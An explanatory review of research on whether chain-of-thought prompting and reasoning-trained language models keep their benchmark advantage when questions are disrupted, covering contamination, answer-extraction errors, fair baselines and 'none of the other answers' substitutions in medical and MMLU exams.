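# Do Chain-of-Thought Prompting and Reasoning-Trained Models Keep Their Advantage When Benchmark Patterns Are Disrupted?

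## Prompting modes, reasoning-trained models and disrupted benchmarks

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each token based on the text before it. Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. GSM8K, for example, contains grade-school math word problems, and MMLU contains thousands of multiple-choice questions from academic and professional subjects. The usual score is accuracy, the percentage of questions a model answers correctly. On many benchmarks, accuracy rises when the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, either because the prompt asks for them or because developers trained the model to produce them.

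Most benchmarks are public, and their questions tend to follow a few set forms, so a model can score well partly because the form is familiar. Such a score is a poor measure of how the model will do on the unpublished questions that users give it. The gap between two models' scores can be misleading for the same reason. To find out how much familiarity matters, researchers disrupt benchmark questions by breaking the familiar form in a way that still leaves a definite correct answer.

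### Four ways to put one question

Chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting gets a model to write intermediate steps before its answer, while direct prompting asks for the answer alone. Either kind can be zero-shot, with no solved examples in the prompt, or few-shot, with a handful of them. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates CoT prompting with a problem about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more, leaving it with 9. The solved example in the prompt is about a man with 5 tennis balls who buys 2 cans of 3 balls each.

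| Mode | What the prompt adds to the question | What the model should write |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot direct | A request for the answer only | A number |
| Few-shot direct | The tennis-ball problem, answered "11" | A number |
| Zero-shot CoT | "Let's think step by step" | Steps in whatever form the model produces, then a number |
| Few-shot CoT | The tennis-ball problem, answered "2 cans of 3 make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11" | 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9 |

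In Wei and colleagues' illustration, the model answers 27 under few-shot direct prompting and 9 under few-shot CoT. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) introduced zero-shot CoT in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*. They prompted the model twice, first for the reasoning and then to extract a final answer from it.

Few-shot direct prompting is the fair baseline for few-shot CoT. Zero-shot direct prompting lacks both the solved examples and the written steps, so if few-shot CoT does better, we cannot tell which of them helped.

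### Reasoning-trained models

Reasoning training changes a model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, whereas CoT prompting leaves them unchanged. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes one training recipe that starts with reinforcement learning, a method that makes rewarded behaviour more likely. For each training question, the system samples 16 responses from the model. A rule-based check compares each response's final number with the known answer or runs its program against test cases. Responses earn rewards for being correct and for placing the reasoning between the required tags. The system subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, divides the result by the group's standard deviation, and adjusts the weights to make above-average responses more likely and below-average ones less likely.

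That reward does not depend on the content of the steps. Nevertheless, the responses of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental model, grew much longer during training, and its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The company added rounds of training on written examples and general tasks for the main model, DeepSeek-R1.

The other common route is distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of another model that has already been through extensive reinforcement learning (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) states that distilling the smaller Qwen3 models took a tenth of the computing time of the full training procedure. Distilled models learn from another model's written reasoning, so results for them may not carry over to models that learned by trial and error.

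Many reasoning-trained models also let users set how much they reason. Qwen3, a hybrid model, lets users turn its "thinking" mode on or off with a flag in the prompt. Users can also cap the length of its reasoning. When the reasoning reaches the cap, the software inserts an instruction to answer from the reasoning so far. OpenAI offers effort levels ranging from "none" to "max", though the available levels depend on the model.

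Prompting and training are separate sources of advantage, and their benefits do not simply add up. DeepSeek found that few-shot prompting consistently lowered DeepSeek-R1's performance. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, a guide to its older o-series models, advises against telling these models to think step by step, because the instruction is unnecessary and sometimes hinders them. A study of CoT prompting in models without reasoning training is therefore weak evidence about reasoning-trained models, and vice versa.

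Researchers can also remove most of the written reasoning while keeping the training. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) does this by prefilling the model's reasoning block with one sentence declaring the thinking finished, so the model goes straight to its solution. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) instead takes a base model, which has had no reasoning training, and steers its internal activity towards particular reasoning behaviours at moments chosen with the help of a reasoning-trained counterpart. The share of the gap between the two models that this steering closes indicates how far training taught the reasoning model when to use abilities it already had.

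### Matched pairs

To credit a difference in scores to reasoning, a study needs a matched pair, meaning two conditions that differ only in reasoning. Comparing a standard model with a reasoning-trained model from another family can't separate the effect of reasoning from the effects of size, training data and age. DeepSeek-R1 and the standard model DeepSeek-V3 share a base model but differ in all their later training. A hybrid model with thinking on and off is a closer match because the weights are identical, but the test conditions can still differ. In their own tests, the Qwen3 developers used different sampling settings for the two modes and, on one coding benchmark, a different prompt.

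Output limits can invalidate a comparison between thinking and non-thinking modes. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) ran the small model Qwen3-8B on all 1,319 GSM8K test questions, with the same cap on output in both modes. At 256 tokens, the model scored 87.5% with thinking off and 18.0% with thinking on. The cap cut off 98.6% of the thinking responses, and the few that finished were all correct. Thinking mode matched non-thinking mode only when the cap reached 2,048 tokens. A disruption that lengthens a model's reasoning could also push responses over a cap, and the result would look like a failure to reason. OpenAI advises developers to reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when they start working with its models.

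The same experiment shows that "thinking off" differs from direct prompting. With thinking off, Qwen3-8B still used an average of 153 tokens per question, far more than it would need to give only a number, so it was evidently writing out some kind of solution. An on/off comparison in a hybrid model often compares long reasoning with short reasoning.

Researchers cannot make even that on/off comparison with the strongest current models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra rejects the "none" setting, and Anthropic's *Thinking* page lists Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 among the models on which users cannot turn thinking off. Researchers can compare low effort with high effort on these models, which measures the effect of more reasoning. They have to use other models, such as Qwen3 or the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, to compare results with thinking on and off.

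### Contamination and solution templates

Familiarity can affect a benchmark score in two ways. The cruder one is contamination, the presence of benchmark items or close copies in a model's training data. Cheng, Chang and Wu (2025), in *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models*, warn that it leads researchers to overestimate how well models generalise. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the usual routes. Developers collect web pages that include the benchmark's files, or blog posts and teaching materials that reproduce its problems. They fine-tune models on question sets that resemble the benchmark, and some deliberately include test items to climb a leaderboard. Filters that remove exact copies miss paraphrases. New benchmarks help only briefly because people soon copy them across repositories and discussion forums, as *LLM Benchmark Datasets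 Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points out.

A model can also benefit from familiarity with a type of problem without having seen the specific item. Thousands of word problems have the same structure as the cafeteria problem (someone has some things, uses some, gets more), and a model may have learned to subtract and then add whenever a problem sounds like that. People learn such templates too, and they give right answers as long as new problems fit them. A model goes wrong when it applies one to a problem that doesn't fit. The literature review in *Implicit Reasoning Steering via Concept Chaining* (2026) cites several studies that trace failures on modified problems to this kind of shallow dependence. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) sets the standard that a model which understands a problem should be unaffected by changes to its surface.

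Reasoning training does not obviously protect models against disrupted benchmark patterns. DeepSeek and the Qwen3 developers trained on mathematics, coding and logic problems with checkable answers, and the benchmarks contain many problems of the same kinds. Higher scores after training may reflect better problem-solving, more practice with benchmark-like problems, or both. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (Anand, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) raises the same doubt about gains reported across the field, which might come from prompting or benchmark-specific structure without any improvement in general reasoning.

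### Kinds of disruption

Researchers have disrupted benchmarks in at least six ways. Most of the examples below alter the cafeteria problem.

| Disruption | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| New numbers | The cafeteria has 41 apples, uses 17 and buys 8. | 32 |
| Irrelevant details | Five of the 23 apples are smaller than the rest. | 9, as before |
| Replaced answer option | The choices are 3, 27, 49 and "none of the other answers". | "None of the other answers" |
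| Altered puzzle | A farmer must ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river, in a boat that holds all of them at once. | One crossing (the classic version takes seven) |
| Encoded text | Every letter moves one place along the alphabet, so "apples" becomes "bqqmft". | 9, as before |
| Changed rules | All numbers, including the answer, are in base 8. | 11 |

These changes test different things. New numbers make a memorised answer wrong, but a model can still pass by applying a memorised template such as "subtract, then add". An irrelevant number can lead such a model to add an extra step. In the altered puzzle, the learned solution itself is wrong. Encoding hides the wording by which a model might recognise the problem, whereas changed rules leave the problem recognisable but make the usual arithmetic invalid. Replacing the correct option removes the expected answer from the choices,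 so a model can still choose correctly by working out 9, but not by picking the most plausible number listed.

Disrupting a benchmark can also make its questions harder for reasons unrelated to familiarity. Larger numbers make the arithmetic harder, encoded questions require an extra decoding step, and base 8 adds a conversion that many people would get wrong. A drop in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model relied on memorised patterns, unless the study controls for difficulty.

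### Drop and advantage

Let A be a model's accuracy on the original questions and B its accuracy on the disrupted versions. Then:

- Absolute drop = A − B, in percentage points
- Relative drop = (A − B) ÷ A
- Advantage before disruption = A of the reasoning-trained model − A of the standard model
- Advantage after disruption = B of the reasoning-trained model − B of the standard model

The same formulas apply to two prompting modes in one model. The change in the reasoning-trained model's advantage equals the standard model's absolute drop minus the reasoning-trained model's absolute drop. The advantage therefore grows whenever the standard model loses more points, even if the reasoning-trained model also loses many. Two hypothetical tests illustrate this.

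| Test and model | Original | Disrupted | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1, reasoning-trained | 90% | 75% | 15 points | 17% |
| Test 1, standard | 70% | 40% | 30 points | 43% |
| Test 2, reasoning-trained | 90% | 60% | 30 points | 33% |
| Test 2, standard | 70% | 55% | 15 points | 21% |

The reasoning-trained model's score falls in both tests, but its advantage grows from 20 points to 35 in Test 1 and shrinks from 20 points to 5 in Test 2. If a paper reported only the drop in that model's score, readers couldn't tell whether its advantage had grown or shrunk.

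Absolute and relative drops can also rank two models differently. Suppose a reasoning-trained model falls from 90% to 60% and a standard model from 40% to 20%. The advantage shrinks from 50 points to 40, but the reasoning-trained model loses a third of its score while the standard model loses half. Neither measure is the correct one, and a reader needs all four accuracies. *Brittlebench* (2026) makes the comparison with a regression over many questions. Its key term is positive when disruption lowers a model's accuracy less with CoT prompting than without it.

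Both measures become unreliable when scores are near 100%. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the largest Qwen3 model scored 98.0% with thinking on and 91.2% with thinking off, an advantage of 6.8 points. On the harder 2025 AIME, it scored 81.5% and 24.7%, an advantage of 56.8 points. MATH-500 left little room for thinking mode to show a gain. *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) gives the same explanation for a gain of only 1.5 points from thinking mode in a smaller Qwen3 model that already scored 96.1%. A disruption that only makes an easy benchmark harder can therefore widen the advantage, even if neither model was relying on familiar patterns.

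The ceiling also hides drops. A model far more capable than a test requires can handle considerable extra difficulty before its score falls, so a small drop may reflect an easy test more than robust reasoning. A fall from 98% to 96% also looks trivial, although it doubles the number of errors. Scores bunch at the bottom too. Guessing earns 25% on a four-option test, and if two models both fall to that level, neither shows an advantage, regardless of which scored higher before.

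## How prompting modes compare on intact benchmarks

### The original results

CoT prompting became popular because the first gains were very large. Wei and colleagues tested PaLM 540B, a Google model with 540 billion weights, on the GSM8K word problems. It scored 17.9% when the solved examples in its prompt gave only answers, and 56.9% when they included the steps. On LaMDA 137B, a weaker Google model, CoT raised the score from 6.5% to 14.3%. The extra computation from writing more tokens does not seem to explain this gain, because LaMDA scored only 6.4% when it wrote a row of dots in place of the steps. It did no better (6.1%) when it wrote the reasoning after the answer.

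Kojima and colleagues compared all four prompting modes on one OpenAI model, text-davinci-002. Its GSM8K scores were:

| | Answer only | Steps, then answer |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 10.4% | 40.7% |
| Eight solved examples | 15.6% | 48.7% |

Most of the gain came from the reasoning steps. Answer-only examples added 5.2 points, while "Let's think step by step" added 30.3 points without any examples. If few-shot CoT were compared only with zero-shot direct prompting, the full 38.3-point gain would appear to come from reasoning, including the 5.2 points from answer-only examples.

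### Subjects that benefit

The gains from chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting are mostly confined to mathematics, logic and symbol manipulation. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, collected 1,218 comparisons of CoT with direct prompting from 110 conference papers. On average, CoT added 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as tracking a coin through several flips), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, average accuracy was 56.8% with CoT and 56.1% without it.

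The team then ran 14 models on 20 datasets and found the same division. On MMLU, as much as 95% of the total gain from CoT came from questions where the question or the response contained an equals sign. The researchers also separated planning, such as turning a problem into equations, from solving the equations. CoT helped mainly with solving, and an external solver did better at that than CoT.

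A benchmark's subject therefore limits what we can learn from disrupting it. Chain-of-thought prompting has no advantage to lose on commonsense questions, and averaging over all of MMLU dilutes any change in its mathematical subjects.

### Worked examples and newer models

Many newer models write out steps without being asked, and worked examples can make them less accurate. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on GSM8K. Mathstral is tuned for mathematical reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is a general model with strong mathematics, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is a general model without that emphasis. The few-shot prompts contained 1 to 16 randomly chosen problems with solutions, and they averaged the scores over ten runs. The solutions were either the human-written ones in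 GSM8K's training set or ones the model itself had generated beforehand for the same problems.

| Prompt | Mathstral | Qwen2.5 | Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 83.8% | 88.6% | 67.3% |
| Question and "Let's think step by step" | 86.1% | 90.9% | 81.4% |
| Human-written examples, best result | 74.2% | 87.6% | 80.3% |
| Model's own step-by-step examples, best result | 85.5% | 91.6% | 84.4% |

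Mathstral did almost 10 points worse with human-written examples than with the question alone, even though using the best few-shot result favours the examples. Qwen2.5 did only 1 point worse. (The paper's text gives 83.4% as Qwen2.5's best score with such examples, but its results table includes a score of 87.6%.) Llama-3.1 did better with examples and also with the step-by-step phrase. Given only the question, it could state an answer before reasoning. On one problem about mixing drinks, it first answered 16 litres, reached the correct 15 in its working and then returned to 16.

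Pushkin and colleagues explain these results as a trade-off between guidance and distraction. A worked example guides the model to write steps, which helps if it would otherwise answer immediately. But the example also pushes the model to imitate an unfamiliar style and format, and may introduce irrelevant content. Once a model writes steps unprompted, the example adds little guidance but still distracts it.

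Results with the models' own examples support this account, since those examples have a familiar style and barely lowered Mathstral's score. The evidence on format is mixed. With four human-written examples, adding an instruction about answer format lowered Qwen2.5's score from 87.6% to 82.8% but raised Mathstral's from 72.1% to 73.7%. Models may also copy the brevity of human-written solutions and skip steps they need. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, suspected this of Ministral-8B, which seemed to pick up simplified reasoning from its examples.

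Pushkin and colleagues call Mathstral and Qwen2.5 "reasoning-specialized", but neither is a long-reasoning model like DeepSeek-R1. The study also had no direct-prompting condition, in which models must answer without writing steps. Models given only the question could still write steps, so the scores can be used to compare ways of eliciting reasoning, but not to measure how much reasoning helps.

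### Errors in reading the answer

A scoring program has to find the final answer in the model's response, and it can fail more often for one prompting mode than for another. Pushkin and colleagues first used a rule that looked for GSM8K's answer format, four hash signs followed by a number. With one example and no format instruction, Qwen2.5 scored 3.0%, and the rule found no valid answer in 96.5% of the responses. When the researchers then asked the model to restate its final answer as a single number, the same solutions scored 86.9%.

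This error also made examples appear to improve Qwen2.5's mathematics. Under the rule, its score rose from 3.0% with one example to 81.1% with sixteen because the examples taught it where to put the hash signs. When it restated its answers, its score fell slightly, from 86.9% to 84.5%.

Cheng and colleagues found a similar fault in widely used evaluation software, which took the last number in a response as the answer even though zero-shot responses often put the answer in a marked box. A response that boxed the correct answer, 9, and then mentioned the original 23 apples would have been marked wrong. After they corrected this, zero-shot CoT matched or beat few-shot CoT for most recent models. They also replaced half the words in the few-shot examples with "XXX", and the scores of the larger Qwen2.5 models barely changed in most settings, which suggests that those models used little of the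 mathematics in the examples. Weaker and older models such as Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B improved with examples even under the corrected scoring.

Extraction errors can also distort the comparison between CoT and direct prompting. On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions, Kojima and colleagues recorded 12.7% for zero-shot direct prompting and 54.8% for zero-shot CoT. Guessing would get about half of the questions right, so the 12.7% score suggests that many answers could not be extracted. When the researchers changed the phrase that asked for the final answer, direct prompting scored 54.3% and CoT 52.3%, so CoT went from 42 points ahead to 2 points behind.

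### Direct answers that contain reasoning

A model may also reason when the prompt tells it not to. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, examined 20 published comparisons and found that in 16 of them nothing prevented the model from reasoning in its "direct" answer. They then measured direct accuracy in two ways:

- **Requested answer:** the prompt asks for the final answer without any working.
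- **Forced answer:** the researchers write the opening of the answer into the model's reply and stop the model after at most 16 more tokens.

In a panel of 29 models, requested answers were longer than 16 tokens on 43% of questions in both GSM8K and MATH-500. Roughly two-thirds of a sample of these long answers contained a real reasoning step. On MATH-500, the long answers were correct 38.0% of the time, compared with 17.7% for forced answers and 46.9% for CoT on the same questions. These supposedly direct answers therefore already had much of the benefit of reasoning.

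The difference was especially large for Qwen4-Max, a commercial model that the team ran with its reasoning mode off. On MATH-500, CoT added 2.7 points to its requested-answer accuracy but 16.0 points to its forced-answer accuracy. Ariel and colleagues offer a simple approximation, in which w is the share of requested answers that are long:

Gain over requested answers ≈ (1 − w) × gain over forced answers

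For Qwen4-Max, w was 79%, so the formula predicts 0.21 × 16.0 = 3.4 points, close to the observed 2.7. The correction worked less well outside mathematics, where an answer can be long without containing any reasoning.

The choice of baseline also changed the apparent effect of examples. On GSM8K, five answer-only examples lowered accuracy by 5.7 points when the researchers requested the answer and raised it by 2.9 points when they forced it. The examples almost stopped the models from reasoning, cutting the share of long answers from 43.7% to 4.0%. Few-shot direct prompting is therefore closer to a no-reasoning baseline than a zero-shot request is. Wei and colleagues used such examples in their original baseline, so this problem probably affected their results less.

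Comparing CoT with forced answers shows how much written reasoning contributes, although one model in the panel behaved unusually when the researchers began its reply. Comparing it with requested answers shows how much a CoT prompt adds for someone who would otherwise ask for the answer alone. In about a fifth of model pairs, switching baselines changed which model gained more from CoT, so results from studies with different baselines are hard to compare.

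### Very small models

Wei and colleagues found that CoT lowered the scores of small models, but those scores were already close to zero. LaMDA 8B, for instance, fell from 3.2% to 1.6% on GSM8K. Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula (2026), in *The economics of accuracy for medical reasoning with large language models*, found a clearer loss on 7,663 medical questions. They compared three sizes of Google's Gemma-3:

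| Model | Direct | CoT | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 1B | 34.6% | 27.7% | −6.9 points |
| Gemma-3 4B | 44.1% | 40.2% | −3.9 points |
| Gemma-3 27B | 55.3% | 58.4% | +3.1 points |

Answer extraction failed for at most about 2% of responses, too few to explain why a short chain of thought lowered the score of the smallest model (1B). The length of the reasoning seems to matter. When the researchers kept prompting this model to continue until it had written about 1,024 tokens of reasoning, it scored 46.2%, well above its score when answering directly.

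CoT also lowered larger models' accuracy when they lacked the necessary information. PubMedQA contains questions about the findings of particular medical papers. Without the papers' abstracts, CoT lowered accuracy for all five models in the study, including both 27B models. With the abstracts in the prompt, CoT raised Gemma-3 27B's accuracy from 60.0% to 68.4%.

### Reasoning-trained models

DeepSeek recommends a zero-shot prompt for its reasoning-trained model, with a description of the problem and the output format (*DeepSeek-R1*). Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, tested whether that advice holds when the examples are better. They gave five smaller reasoning-trained models examples that closely matched each test question, with reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. On the 2025 AIME, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6% to 16%, and three examples lowered it by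 as much as 35%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, three examples lowered it by 4% to 8%. AIME has only 30 questions, so individual scores are noisy, but accuracy fell for every model on both benchmarks.

Wang and colleagues describe two causes. Models sometimes copied steps from an example that only looked similar. In one case, both problems used the digits 1 to 8, and the model reused the example's method of splitting them into two groups, which didn't fit the new question. In other cases, the model failed to pick up a strategy that would have helped. The first error resembles misusing a memorised template, except that the template is in the prompt.

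The examples did contain useful information. In one procedure, models turned an example into general advice, solved the new problem without seeing the example's solution, and then refined their reasoning. A 7-billion-parameter distilled model scored 12.0 points higher on AIME with this procedure than with no example. The procedure also uses extra computation, so the advice may not account for the whole gain.

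Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*, reached the opposite conclusion. Across seven reasoning models and six mathematics benchmarks, CoT prompts improved accuracy in 72% of cases. But their baseline scores look wrong. On the 2024 AIME with no CoT prompt, a distilled model with 32 billion weights scored 10.0%, while one with 8 billion scored 36.7%. The larger model averaged 414 "reflections", such as "Wait", per question, which suggests it was stuck in loops. Five worked examples raised its score to 43.3% but lowered the smaller model's to 23.3%. The examples probably helped the larger model because it was malfunctioning, so its improvement is weak evidence that they help a model that is working normally.

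Reasoning mode doesn't help on every intact task. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tests character-level tasks such as finding the longest string. With four examples in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B scored 95.2% with thinking off and 88.6% with it on. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), Hobor, Brcic and colleagues asked nine reasoning models to estimate population statistics and found no consistent gain from greater reasoning effort.

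Their experiment also shows that a token limit can make less reasoning look more accurate if only valid answers are scored. At low effort, DeepSeek-Reasoner had only 2,000 tokens for thinking and gave no valid answer to 88.8% of the questions. Its median error on the questions it did answer was 5.9%, compared with 24.2% at high effort, when it answered every question. The low-effort run had apparently finished only the easier questions.

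### Choosing a fair baseline

No single prompt is fair to every model. These results suggest the following comparisons for tasks where reasoning might help:

| Kind of model | Condition with reasoning | Condition without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Older or very small standard model | Few-shot CoT | The same examples with answers only |
| Recent standard model | Zero-shot CoT | A forced answer |
| Reasoning-trained model | The question and output format, with a generous token limit | Thinking off and a forced answer, if the model allows both |

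If researchers can't force an answer, they can ask for the answer alone and report how many responses were long. They should also count invalid answers in every condition.

Even when two models get the same prompt, the choice of prompt can create or hide an advantage. Pushkin and colleagues compared Mathstral, a mathematics model, with Llama-3.1 on the same questions. Mathstral led by 16.5 points when both models saw only the question, and by 4.7 points when the prompt added "Let's think step by step". With human-written examples, Llama-3.1 led by 6.1 points, based on each model's best score.

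Disruption can make a poor baseline worse. Ariel and colleagues found that models asked for an answer were more likely to reason in it when the question was harder. Each 10-point rise in difficulty (the rate at which other models' forced answers were wrong) multiplied the odds of a long answer by 1.11. If a disruption raised difficulty by 30 points, the share of long answers would grow from 43% to about 51%. By their formula, the measured gain from CoT would then shrink by about a seventh, even if written reasoning were as useful as before.

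## When the correct option becomes "none of the other answers"

Suppose a multiple-choice question describes a patient with pain in the lower right abdomen and a scan showing an inflamed appendix. The options are appendicitis, cholecystitis, pancreatitis and diverticulitis. Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use this case in *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* to illustrate a disruption that replaces "appendicitis" with "none of the above" and changes nothing else.

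The patient still has appendicitis, so a model that works out the diagnosis can answer correctly, but one that picks the most plausible disease listed can't. Unlike altered clinical puzzles, which make the usual diagnosis wrong, this substitution leaves the medicine unchanged. It also works in any subject, and a program can apply it to thousands of questions.

The substitution doesn't work for some questions. If a question asks for the best treatment, removing the best option may leave a second-best option that is now defensible. Researchers have to find and exclude these questions, or they will mark reasonable answers wrong.

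### A test on 68 medical questions

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) sampled 100 questions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions, and replaced each correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked the altered questions and found the new option correct in 68 of them. Six models answered both versions of these 68 questions with zero-shot CoT prompts.

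| Model | Original | Modified | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning-trained) | 92.65% | 83.82% | 8.82 points |
| o3-mini (reasoning-trained) | 95.59% | 79.41% | 16.18 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.24% | 61.76% | 26.47 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.65% | 58.82% | 33.82 points |
| GPT-4o | 85.29% | 48.53% | 36.76 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.88% | 42.65% | 38.24 points |
| *Average, two reasoning-trained models* | 94.1% | 81.6% | 12.5 points |
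| *Average, four standard models* | 86.8% | 52.9% | 33.8 points |

All six models did worse on the modified questions, but the reasoning-trained models' average advantage grew from about 7 points to about 29. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash had identical scores on the original questions, but DeepSeek-R1 scored 25 points higher on the modified ones.

The models come from five developers and differ in much more than reasoning training, so this is not a matched comparison. The closest pair is OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o, and o3-mini's lead grew from 10 points to 31. The study also had no direct-prompting condition, so it can't show whether the CoT prompt helped any of the models on the modified questions.

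The article's text gives drops of 33.82 points for Claude, 36.76 for Gemini and 26.47 for GPT-4o, which disagree with its table. The figures above follow the table, where the drops match the accuracies. The group averages would be the same either way, since all three are standard models.

The confidence intervals are also a problem, because the researchers probably calculated them from a different set of 74 questions. On 68 questions, a drop can only be a multiple of 1/68 (1.47 points). The interval for DeepSeek-R1's drop runs from 2.70 to 18.92 points, and neither endpoint is a multiple of 1/68. All twelve endpoints in the table are multiples of 1/74.

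Bedi and colleagues describe even DeepSeek-R1's decline as statistically significant. They used the McNemar test, which compares the number of questions a model newly got wrong with the number it newly got right. DeepSeek-R1 had a net loss of six questions. The exact version of the test gives p = 0.03 if it newly got six wrong and none right, but p = 0.07 if it newly got seven wrong and one right, so the drop is borderline at best. The difference between the groups is much clearer, with the reasoning-trained models losing 17 of 136 possible correct answers and the standard models losing 92 of 272.

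### Public and private exams

Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, had already tried the same substitution on a much larger scale, using 13,346 MMLU questions and 950 questions from UNED-Access 2024, an unpublished Spanish university-entrance exam. Professional translators translated the MMLU questions into Spanish and the exam questions into English. Across 16 models, the average relative drop in English was 57% on MMLU and 50% on UNED-Access. On MMLU in English, o3-mini fell from 89% to 65%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 40% and GPT-3.5 Turbo from 66% to 9%.

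Models had to give only the letter of the answer, and their replies began with the prefilled text "Letter of the correct answer:". Standard models therefore answered directly, whereas Bedi and colleagues had asked them to reason.

The study includes a nearly matched pair. DeepSeek-R1-70B is a Llama model with 70 billion weights that DeepSeek distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and Llama-3-70B is a standard model of the same size. (The match is imperfect because DeepSeek started from Llama 3.3, a later release.)

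| Exam | DeepSeek-R1-70B | Llama-3-70B | DeepSeek-R1-70B's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, English | 72% → 60% | 78% → 30% | −6 → +30 points |
| MMLU, Spanish | 72% → 44% | 73% → 25% | −1 → +19 points |
| Private exam, English | 60% → 54% | 75% → 41% | −15 → +13 points |
| Private exam, Spanish | 77% → 65% | 77% → 41% | 0 → +24 points |

The reasoning-trained model matched or trailed Llama-3-70B on the original questions but scored well above it on the modified ones in every comparison. The size of its drop varied with language, though. On MMLU it lost 28 points in Spanish and only 12 in English, while Llama-3-70B lost 48 in both.

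Some of DeepSeek-R1-70B's scores on the original questions look wrong. On the private exam it scored 17 points lower in English than in Spanish, while no other model's two scores differed by more than 4 points. On the English MMLU questions in elementary mathematics, it got about 41% right when the correct answer was listed and about 73% right when it wasn't (converted from the paper's chance-corrected scores), even though removing the correct answer can't make the arithmetic easier. Perhaps the letter-only prompt stopped the model from reasoning on many questions, or the scoring program misread its replies. The model may also have tended to choose the "none" option when it was unsure. If its original scores are too low, its drops look too small, so this pair is weaker evidence than the table suggests.

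After the substitution, o3-mini's chance-corrected score (0 for guessing, 1 for perfect) on the private exam in English stayed at 0.98 in mathematics and 1.00 in advanced mathematics, but fell from 0.85 to 0.26 in psychology and from 0.65 to 0.05 in literature. A model can calculate the answer to a mathematics problem and see that it isn't listed. In literature it often has to decide whether each remaining option is wrong, which is harder when an option can be partly right.

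Some of the apparent errors may also be reasonable answers, since removing the best option can leave an acceptable second-best one. Sánchez Salido and colleagues used a program to remove questions that already had options such as "all of the above", but they describe no check for second-best answers. *WiCkeD* (Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe, 2025) estimates that about 20% of MMLU questions ask for the best of several acceptable options. Such questions lower every model's score, so they distort the drops in score more than the advantage from reasoning.

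Sánchez Salido and colleagues read the larger drop on MMLU as a sign of contamination, since models can't have memorised an unpublished exam. But the two exams also differ in subjects and difficulty. The researchers also state in their abstract that drops were larger in each exam's original language, but their averages show the reverse. For MMLU, originally written in English, the average relative drop was 56.9% in English and 58.4% in Spanish. For the private exam, originally written in Spanish, it was 49.8% in Spanish and 50.2% in English. In a summary of their later version, *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning* (2026), they describe the differences between languages as minimal and the effects of contamination as partial.

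### Replacing an option at random

In both studies, the "none" option was correct on every modified question. A model that always chose it would score 100% on those questions, so the tests can't distinguish a model that detects that the correct answer is missing from one that tends to choose "none" anyway.

In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) gave models reading-comprehension questions with "none of these" as an answer option. They removed the correct answer from two in five questions and turned thinking off where they could.

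| Model | Chose a wrong option when the answer was missing | Chose "none" when the answer was there |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10% | 18% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38% | 27% |

Qwen2.5-7B appeared more robust than the larger and newer Qwen3-32B on questions with missing answers, at least partly because it tended to choose "none" more often. When the correct answer was available, Qwen2.5-7B rejected it more than twice as often as Qwen3-32B did.

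Elhady and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing a random option with "None of the above", which made it the correct answer a quarter of the time on questions with four options. They trained a classifier to find questions that ask for the best of several acceptable answers, and left those unchanged. Under direct prompting with five solved examples, each of 18 models lost between 7.2 and 19.7 points on average across the benchmarks.

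They then compared direct prompting with zero-shot CoT on MMLU and related benchmarks. With CoT, the drops ranged from 1.4 to 14.6 points. The table shows two distilled reasoning models, two standard models of similar size, and the average for all 14 models. The original scores are the modified scores plus the reported drops.

| Model | Direct prompting | CoT prompting |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 34.4% → 30.3% | 82.1% → 80.1% |
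| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 46.3% → 43.6% | 60.6% → 57.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B | 34.9% → 30.6% | 77.4% → 74.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 52.4% → 47.1% | 57.1% → 55.4% |
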